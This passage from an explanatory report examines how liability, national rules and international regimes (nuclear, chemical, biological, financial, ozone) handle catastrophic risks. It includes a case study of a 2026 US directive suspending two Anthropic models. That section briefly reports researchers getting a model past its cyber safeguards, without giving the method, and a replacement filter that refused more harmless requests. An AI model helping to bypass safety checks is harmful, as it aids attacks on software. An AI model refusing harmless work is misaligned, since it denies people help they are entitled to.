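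More fundamentally, no insurer could pay for a global disaster. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $700 billion in capital at the end of 2024. That is 7 per cent of the $10 trillion in the example, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes as well. A realistic policy might cover $1 billion, for which a fair premium would be $100,000 a year. That is a hundred times what the company could otherwise expect to pay, but only one ten-thousandth of the expected annual cost to the world. Insurers would also struggle to set the premium when experts disagree about the risk as widely as they do over influenza research.

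Governments have dealt with this problem in nuclear power. American law requires each reactor's owner to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if any reactor has a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Tran notes that states often have to be the reinsurer of last resort for such catastrophes, and questions whether they should be for AI. Taxpayers might accept this for vaccines or energy, which benefit the public, but they have less reason to underwrite a private company's chatbot. A public guarantee also does not make the company pay for the risk it creates.

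Safety rules don't depend on the company's wealth. A regulator can inspect a laboratory, require weekly tests or refuse a licence before anything goes wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

- Who knows more about the risk? A firm usually understands its own work better than an official does, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm.
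- Could the firm pay for the harm? If not, regulation is better.
- Would the victims sue? If they might not, this also favours regulation.
- What does each system cost to run? Courts cost money mainly when harm occurs, while inspectors need paying every year.

A small actor that could harm the whole world would be unable to pay for the damage and might never be sued for it. In Shavell's model, both facts strongly favour regulation over liability. But an official may not know which experiments or AI systems are dangerous until somebody has tried them, so the model suggests that using both regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either alone. Even a perfect combination only controls people whom the government can reach, and a laboratory in a country with lax rules can endanger everyone else.

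### The weakest link

The American economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in 1983 with a story about a flat, circular island called Anarchia. Each citizen owns a slice of land that runs from the centre to the coast, and decides how high to build the sea wall at the edge. When a storm comes, the sea pours over the lowest section and floods everyone. If the walls have heights x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the island's level of protection is

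min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

When each citizen builds part of a shared flood wall, the lowest part determines how well everyone is protected. A citizen gains nothing by building higher than the lowest neighbour, but nobody can leave the work to others, because a citizen who builds a low section gets flooded too. Hirshleifer concluded that people will usually provide more of a weakest-link good like this than of an ordinary public good, where one person's contribution can replace another's.

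Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the idea to countries in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One of his main examples is smallpox eradication, which required every country to get rid of the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the world has since saved more than $1 billion a year on vaccination and treatment. Richer countries had good reason to help pay for vaccination in poorer ones, because they could not stop vaccinating their own people until every country had succeeded. Smallpox shows that countries can solve a weakest-link problem when the weakest members want to succeed and mainly lack money. Money is less useful when a government doesn't care about the danger or profits from lax rules.

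Smallpox eradication had an end point, whereas states would have to prevent the misuse of a dangerous technology every year. Suppose each of n states has a probability r of preventing a disaster on its territory in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − rⁿ. The table gives the result for 195 states, roughly every country in the world, and for 25.

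| Reliability of each state (r) | Chance that at least one of 195 fails in a year | Chance that at least one of 25 fails in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 86% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 18% | 2.5% |
| 99.99% | 1.9% | 0.25% |

Even if every state succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, the world could expect a failure about once every five years. This estimate exaggerates the danger from most present technologies, because many countries have no laboratory or company that could cause a global disaster. The last column is more realistic for a technology that only some countries possess. If many states rely on the same faulty screening software, their failures will be linked. As with the unilateralist's curse, this makes it less likely that at least one will fail, but more likely that many will fail together.

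The table also uses the same reliability for every state. If instead 185 states each succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time and the other ten 95 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure would be 41 per cent. Making the 185 perfect would reduce that only to 40 per cent, while raising the other ten to 99 per cent would reduce it to 11 per cent. A country that is already reliable may therefore protect its citizens better by paying for inspectors abroad than by tightening its own rules.

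People can also choose where to work. A researcher who can't get permission in one country may be able to work in another. Make Sunsets, for example, continued its balloon launches in the United States after Mexico announced a ban. A state with lax rules may then attract a large share of the world's risky projects, which makes a failure there more likely than the state's size would suggest.

### The ILOVEYOU worm

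The Philippines had a gap in its national law in May 2000, when people around the world began to receive emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". Opening the attachment, which looked like a love letter, ran a program that overwrote files and emailed itself to everyone in the user's address book. It infected millions of computers within days, and the Pentagon and the British Parliament shut down their email systems to contain it. Estimates of the damage run to billions of dollars.

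Investigators soon traced the worm to Manila and to Onel de Guzman, who had studied at a computer college there. The Philippines had no law against writing or releasing such a program. Prosecutors tried to use a law on credit-card and password fraud, but the justice department dropped the charges in August 2000 because that law did not cover what he had done. The Philippine Congress had outlawed hacking and computer viruses in June, but the country's constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The United States had punished computer crime since the 1980s but could not have him extradited, because its treaty with the Philippines covered only acts that were crimes in both countries. Twenty years later de Guzman admitted to a British journalist, Geoff White, that he had written the worm. He said he had wanted to steal passwords for internet access he could not afford, and had not expected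 the worm to spread around the world.

The Philippines closed this gap within weeks, and many countries have since agreed to treat computer attacks as crimes and to cooperate in investigating them. The case is therefore weak evidence about today's cybercrime laws, but better evidence about how law handles new technologies, because legislators rarely ban something before anyone has done it. A law also seems unlikely to have deterred somebody who did not foresee the damage.

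### What states owe one another

International law addresses governments that let people on their territory harm other countries. The "no-harm rule" developed from a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes damaged farms and forests in the United States. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal decided that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another, and ordered controls on the smelter. Canada, which had agreed to the arbitration, paid compensation. The International Court of Justice later recognised a general duty to prevent significant environmental harm across borders.

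The duty is one of "due diligence": a state must make a reasonable effort but need not guarantee success. The state should regulate hazardous activities, assess their likely effects, and warn and consult other countries. What counts as reasonable depends on the danger and the state's means. If a terrorist releases a virus despite competent policing, the state has not breached this duty, and the victims have no claim against it on this ground.

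Enforcement is weak even when a state has broken international law. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2010 it ruled that Uruguay had failed in its duty to notify and consult Argentina about a pulp mill Uruguay had authorised on a river the two countries share. The court did not find that the mill had caused unlawful pollution. It ordered no compensation, and the mill stayed open. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, although fallout had damaged farming across Europe. National courts are seldom an alternative, because states are generally immune from being sued in one another's courts. In 2025 an American judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China had refused to take part in the case and rejected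 the judgment.

Some lawyers see human-rights law as a stronger basis for regulating AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI, without a new treaty, because it might cause human extinction. They base this duty partly on the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They also rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law, so states must protect life even from uncertain threats.

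Such an argument could be useful because most countries have already accepted a treaty that protects the right to life. But each step is open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle requires, and some governments, including the United States, deny that it binds them under general international law. Human-rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or control, while most victims of a global disaster would be elsewhere. The UN committee that oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights says states must also consider how activities they control could foreseeably affect people abroad. But of the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, the United States disputes that the treaty applies outside its territory, and China has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

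Even if a court accepted the whole argument, it would still have to decide how much regulation is enough. Druzin and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the first binding treaty on AI, for not directly confronting the risk of extinction. They also mention a California bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. The following year, California passed a narrower law that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage such risks. A government could cite such a law as evidence of due diligence, and a judge might find it hard to say what more the government owed to people abroad. Security Council Resolution 1540 is more specific about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It orders every state to adopt laws against private groups acquiring them.

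### How far national rules can reach

The weakest-link model is too pessimistic when a dangerous activity needs something that only a few countries can supply. Those countries can then restrict the activity far beyond their borders. Advanced computer chips are the clearest case. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the smallest features on the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. The United States also requires licences for some chips made abroad with American technology. In 2020 it used this rule to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

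A large market can have a similar influence. Firms that want to sell in the European Union must follow its rules, and may find it cheaper to apply them everywhere than to make a separate product. Tran mentions the expectation that this "Brussels effect" will spread the EU's approach to AI. Access to the EU market has little influence on a terrorist or a hobbyist with nothing to sell.

Controlling an input works only until someone can replace it. Huawei began selling phones with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, three years after it lost access to TSMC. Software is even harder to control because people can copy it. Open-weight AI models soon catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks, so restricting a closed model may delay access to such capabilities by less than a year.

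### The directive of June 2026

A dispute over two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, shows how quickly one government can act while a single company still controls the technology. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests related to hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

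Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software despite its safeguards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

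The controls lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The United States was able to withdraw the models faster than any international body could have, because Anthropic is an American company and kept the weights on servers it controlled.

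It is less clear that the directive made anyone safer. Anthropic reported that several other models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. These included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the directive did not affect. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but American government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were very strong. However, the government had to decide before anyone had completed these tests, and an official told Axios that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

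Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said the directive gave no details of the security concern. Ten days before the directive, the President had signed an order on AI testing that relied on voluntary cooperation. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that this order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and that critics thought the export controls amounted to licensing.

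Foreign governments had no part in the decision. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Union had to negotiate with the White House over access to a private company's product. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an open letter in which more than 100 American and allied security experts asked for the restrictions to end. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that Washington wanted to deal with a safety problem, not cut off Europe, and used export controls because they were the only legal tool immediately available.

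Even if that is right, the allies still depended on a decision they could not influence. They would have been just as powerless if they had thought the models too dangerous and the United States had wanted to keep them on the market. An American official answers to American voters and has no obligation to give a risk in Canada or Kenya the same weight as one at home.

The directive may also have made similar action harder in future. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said it showed the danger of relying on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). French leaders called for more support for Mistral, a French AI company. At a G7 summit, President Macron discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best models, Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)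 reports. Some European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. If other countries build their own leading models, no single government will be able to order them all withdrawn.

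## How well have existing international bodies enforced their rules?

In June 2026 the United States made Anthropic withdraw a product within hours. None of the main international bodies that police dangerous technologies could have done this, because they make rules for governments and rely on governments to control everyone else. To enforce such a rule, somebody has to watch for breaches, somebody has to decide that one has occurred, and somebody has to impose a penalty. The table shows who does each of these jobs in six regimes. (A regime is a set of rules together with the institutions that run it.)

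| Regime | What it forbids | Who inspects | Who declares a breach | Who can compel | Does it reach non-state actors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Diverting declared or secret nuclear material to weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency | The agency's 35-member Board of Governors | UN Security Council | Hardly; each state guards its own material |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Member states, by vote | Security Council; members can also suspend a state's rights | Through national criminal law |
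| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | Nobody | Nobody; a state can complain to the Security Council | Security Council | Through national law, which nobody checks |
| Resolution 1540 | Letting non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Nobody; a committee reads states' reports | Security Council | Security Council | Yes, through national law |
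| Financial Action Task Force | Weak controls on money laundering and on money for terrorism | Experts from other countries | The task force's members | Banks and investors, by avoiding listed countries | Through banks |
| Montreal Protocol | Making or trading ozone-depleting chemicals beyond agreed limits | Nobody; states report figures and scientists measure the air | Member states | Member states, by restricting trade | Through national law and licences |

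### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes nuclear power and checks that countries don't use it as a cover for making weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges all its members except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept these checks, called safeguards. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors audit the declaration. They weigh and sample the material and fit seals and cameras, aiming to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

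Inspectors cannot find undeclared sites by auditing only the declared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a complex they had been visiting regularly. The agency then began taking swabs that can reveal tiny traces of uranium, and drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places. Most states have accepted the protocol.

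When the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors finds a state in breach, it can report the case to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

North Korea shows how long enforcement can take. It joined the treaty in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in 1992. It claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When it refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites, the Board referred it to the Security Council in April 1993. The Council only urged it to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze the programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions a few days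 later, more than 13 years after the first referral, and North Korea has since tested five more bombs. The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, so better inspections would have made little difference.

Enforcement against Iran worked better at first. The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and sanctions helped bring about a deal in 2015 under which Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed it was keeping to the deal's limits. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

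On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach because it had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, who have not been back to the bombed sites. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency normally checks such material every month.

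In June 2026 the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to order Iran to account for the uranium, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). In September, during Iran's second war with the United States and Israel, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council again. China, Russia and Niger voted against the referral. New sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

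The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the veto. If any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions but not to prevent them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025. Russia and China deny that they were entitled to, and Iran also says that the revival of the sanctions has no legal basis. The clause could not make unwilling governments apply the sanctions.

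Iran's ambassador in Vienna said the airstrikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Iran also argues, in a statement published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026), that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. The IAEA replies that the situation is unprecedented but its checks are still essential. In a report of 13 November 2026, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Since the 2025 war, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. The agency did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The states that tried to stop the programme by force now know less about the uranium than they did when inspectors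 could visit it, though none of this proves that Iran is building a bomb.

Hughes blames such failures on the UN's inability to apply enough military and economic pressure. This explains North Korea fairly well, but the treaty's wider record is better than these two cases suggest. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and inspectors confirmed it. Safeguards helped limit the spread, but so did American military protection, which persuaded several rich countries that they did not need their own bombs.

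The IAEA does little directly about small actors. Its audits may reveal a theft of nuclear material, but national guards and police have to prevent it. A separate convention obliges states to protect nuclear material, but most of the world's weapons-usable material belongs to the nuclear powers' military programmes, which international inspectors do not audit.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has a staff of about 500 in The Hague. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all members' declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, 11 years after the final deadline. Much of the delay came from cost, safety concerns and local opposition to incinerators. Other members let the United States continue on a revised schedule because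 it was plainly trying to finish.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory at short notice. The target cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has requested one in 29 years. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. The power could still deter some cheating, but states have less reason to fear it after decades without a request.

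Syria is the hardest case. In August 2013 a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Under a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy during a civil war. But Syria had not declared everything. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people, according to a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW.

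Russia then vetoed the renewal of that investigation. No member has a veto at the OPCW, so in 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. This penalty was probably too small to matter to a government fighting for survival, and President Assad remained in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new authorities have since helped inspectors look for what he hid.

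The joint investigation also blamed the terrorist group Islamic State for two attacks with mustard agent. Islamic State had signed no treaty, so it had no voting rights to lose. The convention reaches such groups only by requiring each member to make chemical weapons a crime on its territory. This requirement is useful because a country may not already have such a law. When Aum Shinrikyo was making sarin, no Japanese law specifically forbade it, and Japan's parliament passed one within weeks of the subway attack.

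### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A support unit of about four people organises meetings and collects annual reports, which roughly half the members submit. The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. When anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States suspected a breach but had no right to visit the site.

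A state can ask the Security Council to investigate another state. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. There was no good evidence for the accusation, but a well-founded complaint against any of the five permanent members would also fail, because the accused member could veto the inquiry.

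In the 1990s the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to create an inspectorate. The chairman's draft of 2001 provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The Bush administration rejected it that July, arguing that the inspections would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. The talks ended without an agreement.

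The United States left the protocol negotiations in 2001 but has remained a member of the Biological Weapons Convention. Hughes is mistaken in writing that it withdrew from the convention that year. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) records that the US delegation took part in talks on strengthening the convention in August 2026.

The American objection to inspections had some merit. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing kilograms of material, but a few cells can grow into a large stock within days, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine one week and a weapon the next. Inspections might still make a large secret programme harder to hide, as they might have done at Sverdlovsk, but they would be much less likely to detect one researcher storing samples in a freezer.

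Members put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block its report. It failed to adopt one in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). By the end of August 2026, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text. That figure overstates their progress, because the agreed passages bind no one unless the group adopts the whole report, and the remaining passages concern the hardest questions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights export controls on biological materials and equipment. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports.

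The working group's last session is due in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process might collapse. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates have begun to talk privately about using another forum. A successful report would set up one body to advise on science and another to help countries cooperate, and would list what future discussions of verification might cover, but it would not create inspections.

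CBW Events nevertheless gives the convention much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many feared. The convention may deserve some credit, because a ban makes these weapons shameful and denies scientists a respectable career in making them. But many armies had concluded that germs were slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own side.

### Resolution 1540

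In early 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's nuclear bomb, admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. A Malaysian company had made centrifuge parts for the network, but the local police concluded that the company had broken no law. A similar gap in the law protected the author of the ILOVEYOU worm in the Philippines.

That April the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which is binding on every UN member. It defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. States have three main duties:

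1. They must not help non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use such weapons.
3. They must account for and guard related materials, police their borders and control exports.

The Council adopted the resolution in a single vote, which none of its 15 members opposed. The resolution bound all states, whereas a treaty would have bound only those that joined it.

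Enforcement is much weaker than the resolution's legal force suggests. States report on the laws they have passed, and a committee with a small group of experts compares the reports with a checklist. The experts can visit a country only if it invites them. Some states lack trained customs officers or laboratory inspectors, so the committee mostly tries to match them with donors. More than 180 states have sent at least one report. Hughes judged in 2007 that most countries had not brought their domestic rules into line with international agreements of this kind. Many have since passed laws, including Malaysia, which adopted strict export controls in 2010, but having a law does not show that a country's laboratories are guarded.

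The resolution also covers only some small actors. It was designed for terrorists and smugglers, and a virologist who makes a dangerous strain to study it is not making a weapon. The duty to guard dangerous materials may make theft less likely, but it does not require anyone to assess whether the experiment is worth the risk. The resolution does not cover software, AI models or climate intervention unless somebody uses them to help make one of the three kinds of weapon.

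### Listing countries for financial crime

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has had more effect on national laws than many treaty bodies, although it has no treaty and no legal power. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and in October 2001 it added rules against financing terrorism. It publishes 40 recommendations, which more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. Experts from other countries visit each one to assess its laws and how well they work. If the results are bad enough, the FATF may put the country on a public list. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under supervision. The FATF warns other countries to take special precautions with those on the "black list", which are North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

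Banks impose the penalty. They check customers from a listed country more closely, or stop dealing with them, because they fear fines from their own regulators. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that flows of foreign capital into a country fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when the FATF puts it on the grey list. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries outlawed the financing of terrorism sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Pakistan, listed in 2018, convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing in 2020 and left the list in 2022. Pakistan had tolerated him for years, so the listing probably made a difference.

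Financial pressure works only on countries that want foreign money and can get it. North Korea has been on the black list since 2011 and has little left to lose. Governments can also pass the recommended laws without reducing crime. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. The rules also harm honest people, because some banks have stopped serving charities and migrants who send money home.

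The task force's rules do reach individuals, because banks must check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. However, the rules are less likely to catch a cheap attack. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 spent between $400,000 and $500,000, and no bank reported their transactions as suspicious beforehand. The rules are stricter now, but the horsepox project cost far less than the hijackers spent, and a bank would see little difference between purchases for similar work and those of a legitimate laboratory.

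### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals thin the layer over every country, no matter who releases them. Most environmental treaties have disappointed their supporters, but *Lessons for COP30* calls this one a notable exception because it has phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

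Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later rules also banned imports from those countries of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. Scott Barrett, who applied the weakest-link idea to countries, has argued that these measures made joining attractive once enough countries belonged. For example, suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying outside and earns $200 million a year in profit from exporting refrigerators. If members account for a tenth of its export market, the ban costs it $20 million and it is better off outside, but if they account for half, the ban costs it $100 million and it is better off joining. Each country that joins shrinks the market left to outsiders, which gives them more reason to join. Every UN member state eventually joined the treaty.

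Funding and substitute chemicals contributed to this success, along with trade measures. In 1990 rich countries created a fund that has since paid poorer ones several billion dollars to switch to other chemicals, and India and China joined the treaty only after rich countries agreed to the fund. Chemical companies had found substitutes, so the change was cheaper than many had feared. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its targets, members restricted its CFC exports and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000.

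Small firms have also broken the treaty's rules. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although nobody was supposed to be making it. Environmental investigators found Chinese factories using it illegally because it was a cheap way to make insulating foam, and a study in 2019 traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. China's government raided factories and tightened its controls, and emissions soon fell without any international inspector having entered a factory. Air monitoring in South Korea and Japan had identified the region, and the Chinese government had the power to stop the firms and a reputation to protect.

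### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A handful of cases can support almost any view of treaties, so Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to collect every quantitative study of treaties between more than two countries. They searched 11 databases and read through 24,096 records, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies, covering 53 treaties, but only 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically. *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly says the review analyzed 250,000 agreements, which is the number of treaties that exist.

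The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty) and compared six areas of policy. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and some seemed to do harm. For example, countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, perhaps because repressive governments sign human-rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

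The team then looked at four features of the treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Poirier, another member of the team, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that an enforcement mechanism means the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Poirier and Hoffman give fines and expulsion as examples in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, and advise governments that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without such penalties.

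*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study's protocol, set out the comparison in advance, which makes the result on enforcement more credible. However, the protocol also counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, so the definition appears to have narrowed later. The finding is also only a correlation. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the results would have been the same without the penalties. A high Z-statistic is strong evidence that an effect is not zero, but in a huge dataset the effect may still be tiny.

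The review is least informative about rare disasters. Statisticians can count child workers before and after a treaty, but not the pandemics or nuclear wars that a treaty prevented, so a security treaty could be extremely valuable and still show no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough. Their evidence does not fully support their advice against new treaties that lack penalties, but it is a good reason not to assume that a treaty works just because governments have signed it.

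### Help or punishment?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states obey most of their treaties most of the time, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and following an agreed rule is easier than reconsidering it every day. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill to comply, or the time that change takes. They considered sanctions costly to those who impose them, hard to organise and often unfair. They recommended instead a "managerial" approach of openness, technical help, discussion and persuasion, in which a government that keeps breaking the rules has to justify itself repeatedly to its peers.

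George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought this revealed little, because most treaties require little of states. They called a treaty "deep" if it makes states behave very differently than they would have without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating and the stronger the punishment needed to prevent it.

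To deter a country from breaking a treaty, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain, as it does for individual criminals. Suppose the chance of being caught is one half. If cheating on a shallow treaty gains a country $10 million, a penalty of just over $20 million is enough to deter it, and embarrassment alone might do that much damage. If cheating on a deep treaty gains it $1 billion, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion. Perfect compliance with the shallow treaty would therefore be no evidence that embarrassment could enforce the deep one.

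The treaty review partly supports each side. Downs and his co-authors would expect the link it found between penalties and results. But the review also found that effects were largest just after states signed a treaty and smaller after they ratified it or it came into force. Hoffman and Poirier think this means negotiation and persuasion matter more than legal obligation, as Chayes and Chayes would have predicted. It could equally mean that governments sign treaties when they are about to change their policies anyway, which is closer to Downs's view.

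Trade treaties also worked whether or not they had formal enforcement mechanisms, which seems to count against Downs's argument. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* suggests that this is because trade agreements are exchanges. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, which punishes it even if no court orders them to. Such retaliation is useless against lax laboratory safety, because a country that relaxed its own rules in reply would increase the danger to everyone, including itself. States that want to punish a careless neighbour have to take away something else it values, as the Montreal Protocol does with trade and the FATF does with finance.

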